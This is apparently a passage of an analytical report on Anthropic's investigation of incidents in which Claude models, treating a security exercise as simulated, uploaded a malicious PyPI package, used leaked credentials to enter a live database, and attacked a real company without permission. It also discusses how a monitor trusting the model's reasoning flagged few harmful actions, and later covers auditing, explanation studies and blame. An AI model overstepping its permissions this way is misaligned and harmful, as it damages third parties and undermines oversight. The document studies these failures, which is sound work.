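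In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. The harm was therefore limited, but anyone could have installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

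In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed it. It now says that this evidence alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

For the new assessment, researchers read the logs and reasoning, stopped the transcripts at various points to question the model, examined activations, and reran the model with altered evidence. They used these methods to examine three incidents in depth, but assessed the fourth, which they had found more recently, only preliminarily.

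The case for recklessness in Mythos 5 rests mainly on two comparisons:

- The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.
- The researchers reran the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had before.

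Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of reruns, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The comparison with fresh copies probably exaggerates the model's fault, because the copies hadn't been falsely told that there was no internet access. Someone whose employer said an exercise was simulated has a reason to doubt signs that it is real. The reruns are stronger evidence of fault, since the model kept going even after acknowledging that the target might be real.

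The logs show no attempt by any of the models to hide evidence of their actions, and this finding is fairly secure. It remains open whether Mythos 5's reasoning was sincere or whether it had registered more than it wrote. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the researchers told it that the operators would not read its answer. At 234 points in the transcript it referred to the environment as simulated, and at 44 of them the description of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can be wrong.

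The reruns also suggest that the three models made different mistakes:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was a simulation | An unambiguous statement that the host was real |
| An internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission |

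Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unaltered reruns and 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model read data without changing it. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. Teaching this model to recognise real companies would therefore have been the wrong fix.

The internal research model eventually identified its target as a real company and stopped attacking it. When the researchers reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but a judge who had read only the original log would have given it too much credit for a lucky ending.

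The model had no approved way to abandon the task. When the researchers added one, it gave up every time within four steps of finding that its original target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but another configuration error prevented it, and it tried seven more times. The people who set up these tests had made stopping harder than necessary.

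### What the inspection revealed about the developer

Anthropic's assessment also describes how the company chose between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It had trained the other without those tasks and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the variation the company normally saw between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

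The company now says leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, adding a wider range of them reduced the model's average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. The released version scored 4.1.

The decision is harder to fault than it looks after the incidents, because at the time Anthropic had little evidence that the tasks helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. A stricter judge might say that the developer should favour safety when it conflicts with convenience and the evidence is unclear. Either way, the judge needs the test results from before the release, which only the developer has.

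Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead an automatic monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the incidents afterwards, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, however, the monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. It may therefore be safer to judge a transcript both with and without the reasoning.

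### Who gets to look

Anthropic was judging its own model. It chose the tests, relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results, and decided how serious the incidents were. It called them a known problem that current training can fix, a conclusion it had an interest in reaching. In its favour, it replaced a lenient verdict with a harsher one and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

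Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the investigation would initially last eight weeks and that employees could share confidential information. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff had already come across the fourth incident, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

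METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other internal material (METR, 2026). In November 2026 it published a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that review as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

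That review shows that an auditor can see more than it is able to report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had "unprecedented access to internal data" and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

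METR accepts no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access. An auditor that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, even if it never acts on that reason. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth. Laws that require audits could strengthen the auditor's position if they specified what the auditor may examine and publish. The experiments with hidden objectives suggest that auditors should be allowed to examine training data.

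### Do explanations help people spot errors?

People who judge an AI system are more likely to see an explanation next to its advice than to examine its activations, which most of them will never do. In theory, the explanation lets them notice when the reason for a recommendation is bad.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) tested this with 121 people who decided whether to approve loans. An AI made a recommendation for each of 12 applications and was wrong about four. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the AI generally gave to facts such as income and credit score. A third saw the AI's prediction of how much money each choice would make or lose.

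People in the third group tended to follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong, and seemed less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. This result is preliminary because the study was a small pilot that didn't require participants to have lending experience. It is plausible, though, because the predicted profit comes from the same model as the recommendation and so isn't independent evidence. If the model is wrong about the borrower, both will be wrong.

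Jakubik and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that found drawbacks to explanations. In one, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes than people who couldn't, probably because they had too much information to take in. In another, people followed an AI's advice more often when it came with explanations, even when these contained random content. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, much as they seem to take a citation as a sign that an answer is accurate.

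*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with outcome feedback (telling people what actually happened). Across two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw which facts influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the true answer after each prediction.

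The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

If someone starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 60% and settles on 55%, the weight is 0.75. Settling on 65% instead gives 1.25, which overshoots the advice, and settling on 35% gives −0.25, which moves away from it.

Neither kind of explanation reliably increased trust. Outcome feedback did, but it improved people's predictions only modestly, because it made some people overshoot the AI's advice and others go against it. When people had followed the AI and it turned out to be further from the truth than their first guess, they trusted it much less when judging the next couple and often moved their guess away from its advice. They were probably overreacting to luck, since one couple's choice is very weak evidence of an AI's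 general accuracy.

These experiments tested ordinary people who saw brief explanations of simple predictions. They don't rule out that a trained investigator with weeks to study a transcript would do better. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did become more accurate when they saw search results and quotations without the AI's verdict. This evidence came from outside the model, so they could use it to test the model's claim.

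### Can watching a system make it behave worse?

People may use information badly, but a perfectly rational judge might seem to have no reason to refuse it. The economist Bengt Holmström formalized this idea in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In his model, an employer wants to reward effort but can see only results, which also depend on luck. Holmström showed that any further signal, even a noisy one, is worth using in the contract if it reveals something about the worker's effort that the results don't. By this argument, a developer should reward an AI system for its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

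Andrea Prat, another economist, described an exception in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). He distinguished between observing an action's consequences and observing the action itself. People who want to look competent can respond to having their actions observed by doing what a competent person would be expected to do, and ignoring what they know about the particular case.

Suppose a medical adviser must choose between a usual treatment, which is right for 60% of patients, and an unusual one. A strong adviser always knows which treatment is right. A weak adviser has a hunch that is right 70% of the time. The hospital thinks its adviser is equally likely to be strong or weak.

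If advisers follow their own judgement, strong ones recommend the unusual treatment for 40% of patients and weak ones for 46%. A hospital that sees only the recommendation should therefore put the chance that the adviser is strong at 47% after an unusual recommendation and 53% after a usual one. Advisers who care about their reputation will always recommend the usual treatment and be right for only 60% of patients.

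Suppose the hospital also learns whether each recommendation was right. Whichever treatment the adviser recommends, a correct recommendation raises the chance that the adviser is strong to 59%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. Advisers then do best by following their own judgement.

The two arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about the employer. Holmström assumes that the employer decides in advance how to use each signal, and so can give a misleading one no weight. In Prat's model, the employer can't help forming an opinion of the worker, and the worker acts with that opinion in mind.

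Both situations can arise with AI. An investigator who examines a finished model after an accident, and doesn't use the findings for training, is unlikely to make it conform. A developer who trains a coding agent on reviewers' ratings of each step runs a greater risk. If reviewers prefer familiar methods and never learn whether the program worked, training will favour familiar methods even where an unusual one would be better. The remedy in Prat's model is to observe consequences as well as actions, which for the coding agent means testing the finished program.

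### Does something like an intention justify blame?

Inspection may reveal that a model registered a risk and went ahead anyway. People judge seriously harmful actions more harshly when they are intentional, whether a human or a machine acted, so such a finding is likely to affect their verdict. It is less clear whether the finding should affect it, since Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

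Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame depends on what a party believed before acting. When researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was a real outside system, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. If a judge accepts these numbers, the model's blame for harming a real system falls from 0.05 to 0.02 or less. That seems wrong, because a model could then reduce its blame through biased reasoning.

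Negligence law avoids this problem by judging conduct against what a reasonable person would have realised. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 offer a rough equivalent for AI, because they show how a system with the same abilities interprets the evidence when it isn't in the middle of a task. For a fair comparison, they should also receive the original instructions, including the false statement about internet access. A judge could then call the conduct careless without deciding whether the model had beliefs in the human sense.

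Careless conduct does not by itself mean that the model deserves blame. On one common view in philosophy, an agent can deserve blame only if it can recognise reasons and change its behaviour in response to them. Reruns can test part of this. Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when it saw that it lacked permission, while Mythos 5 responded only to the plainest evidence. On this view, Opus 4.7 is the better candidate for blame, although it is also easier to correct. Blame strong enough to justify resentment or punishment may require that the model can understand why harming people is wrong, or that punishment matters to it, and neither probes nor reruns can settle whether a model meets either condition.

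A developer doesn't need to settle whether a model deserves blame before acting. Evidence that the model pursues its task despite signs of harm is a good reason to retrain it, restrict it or trust it less. Such evidence also matters when judging the responsibility of the people involved, because a developer who knows that a model behaves this way can foresee more of the harm it may do.

Describing Mythos 5 as reckless could also distract from the people who told it that it was offline but left it connected to the internet. When Carro and Lagnado described an AI as two separate parts, participants blamed its user less, although the user had done exactly the same thing. A detailed account of how Mythos 5 explained away the evidence could similarly lead readers to blame those people less.
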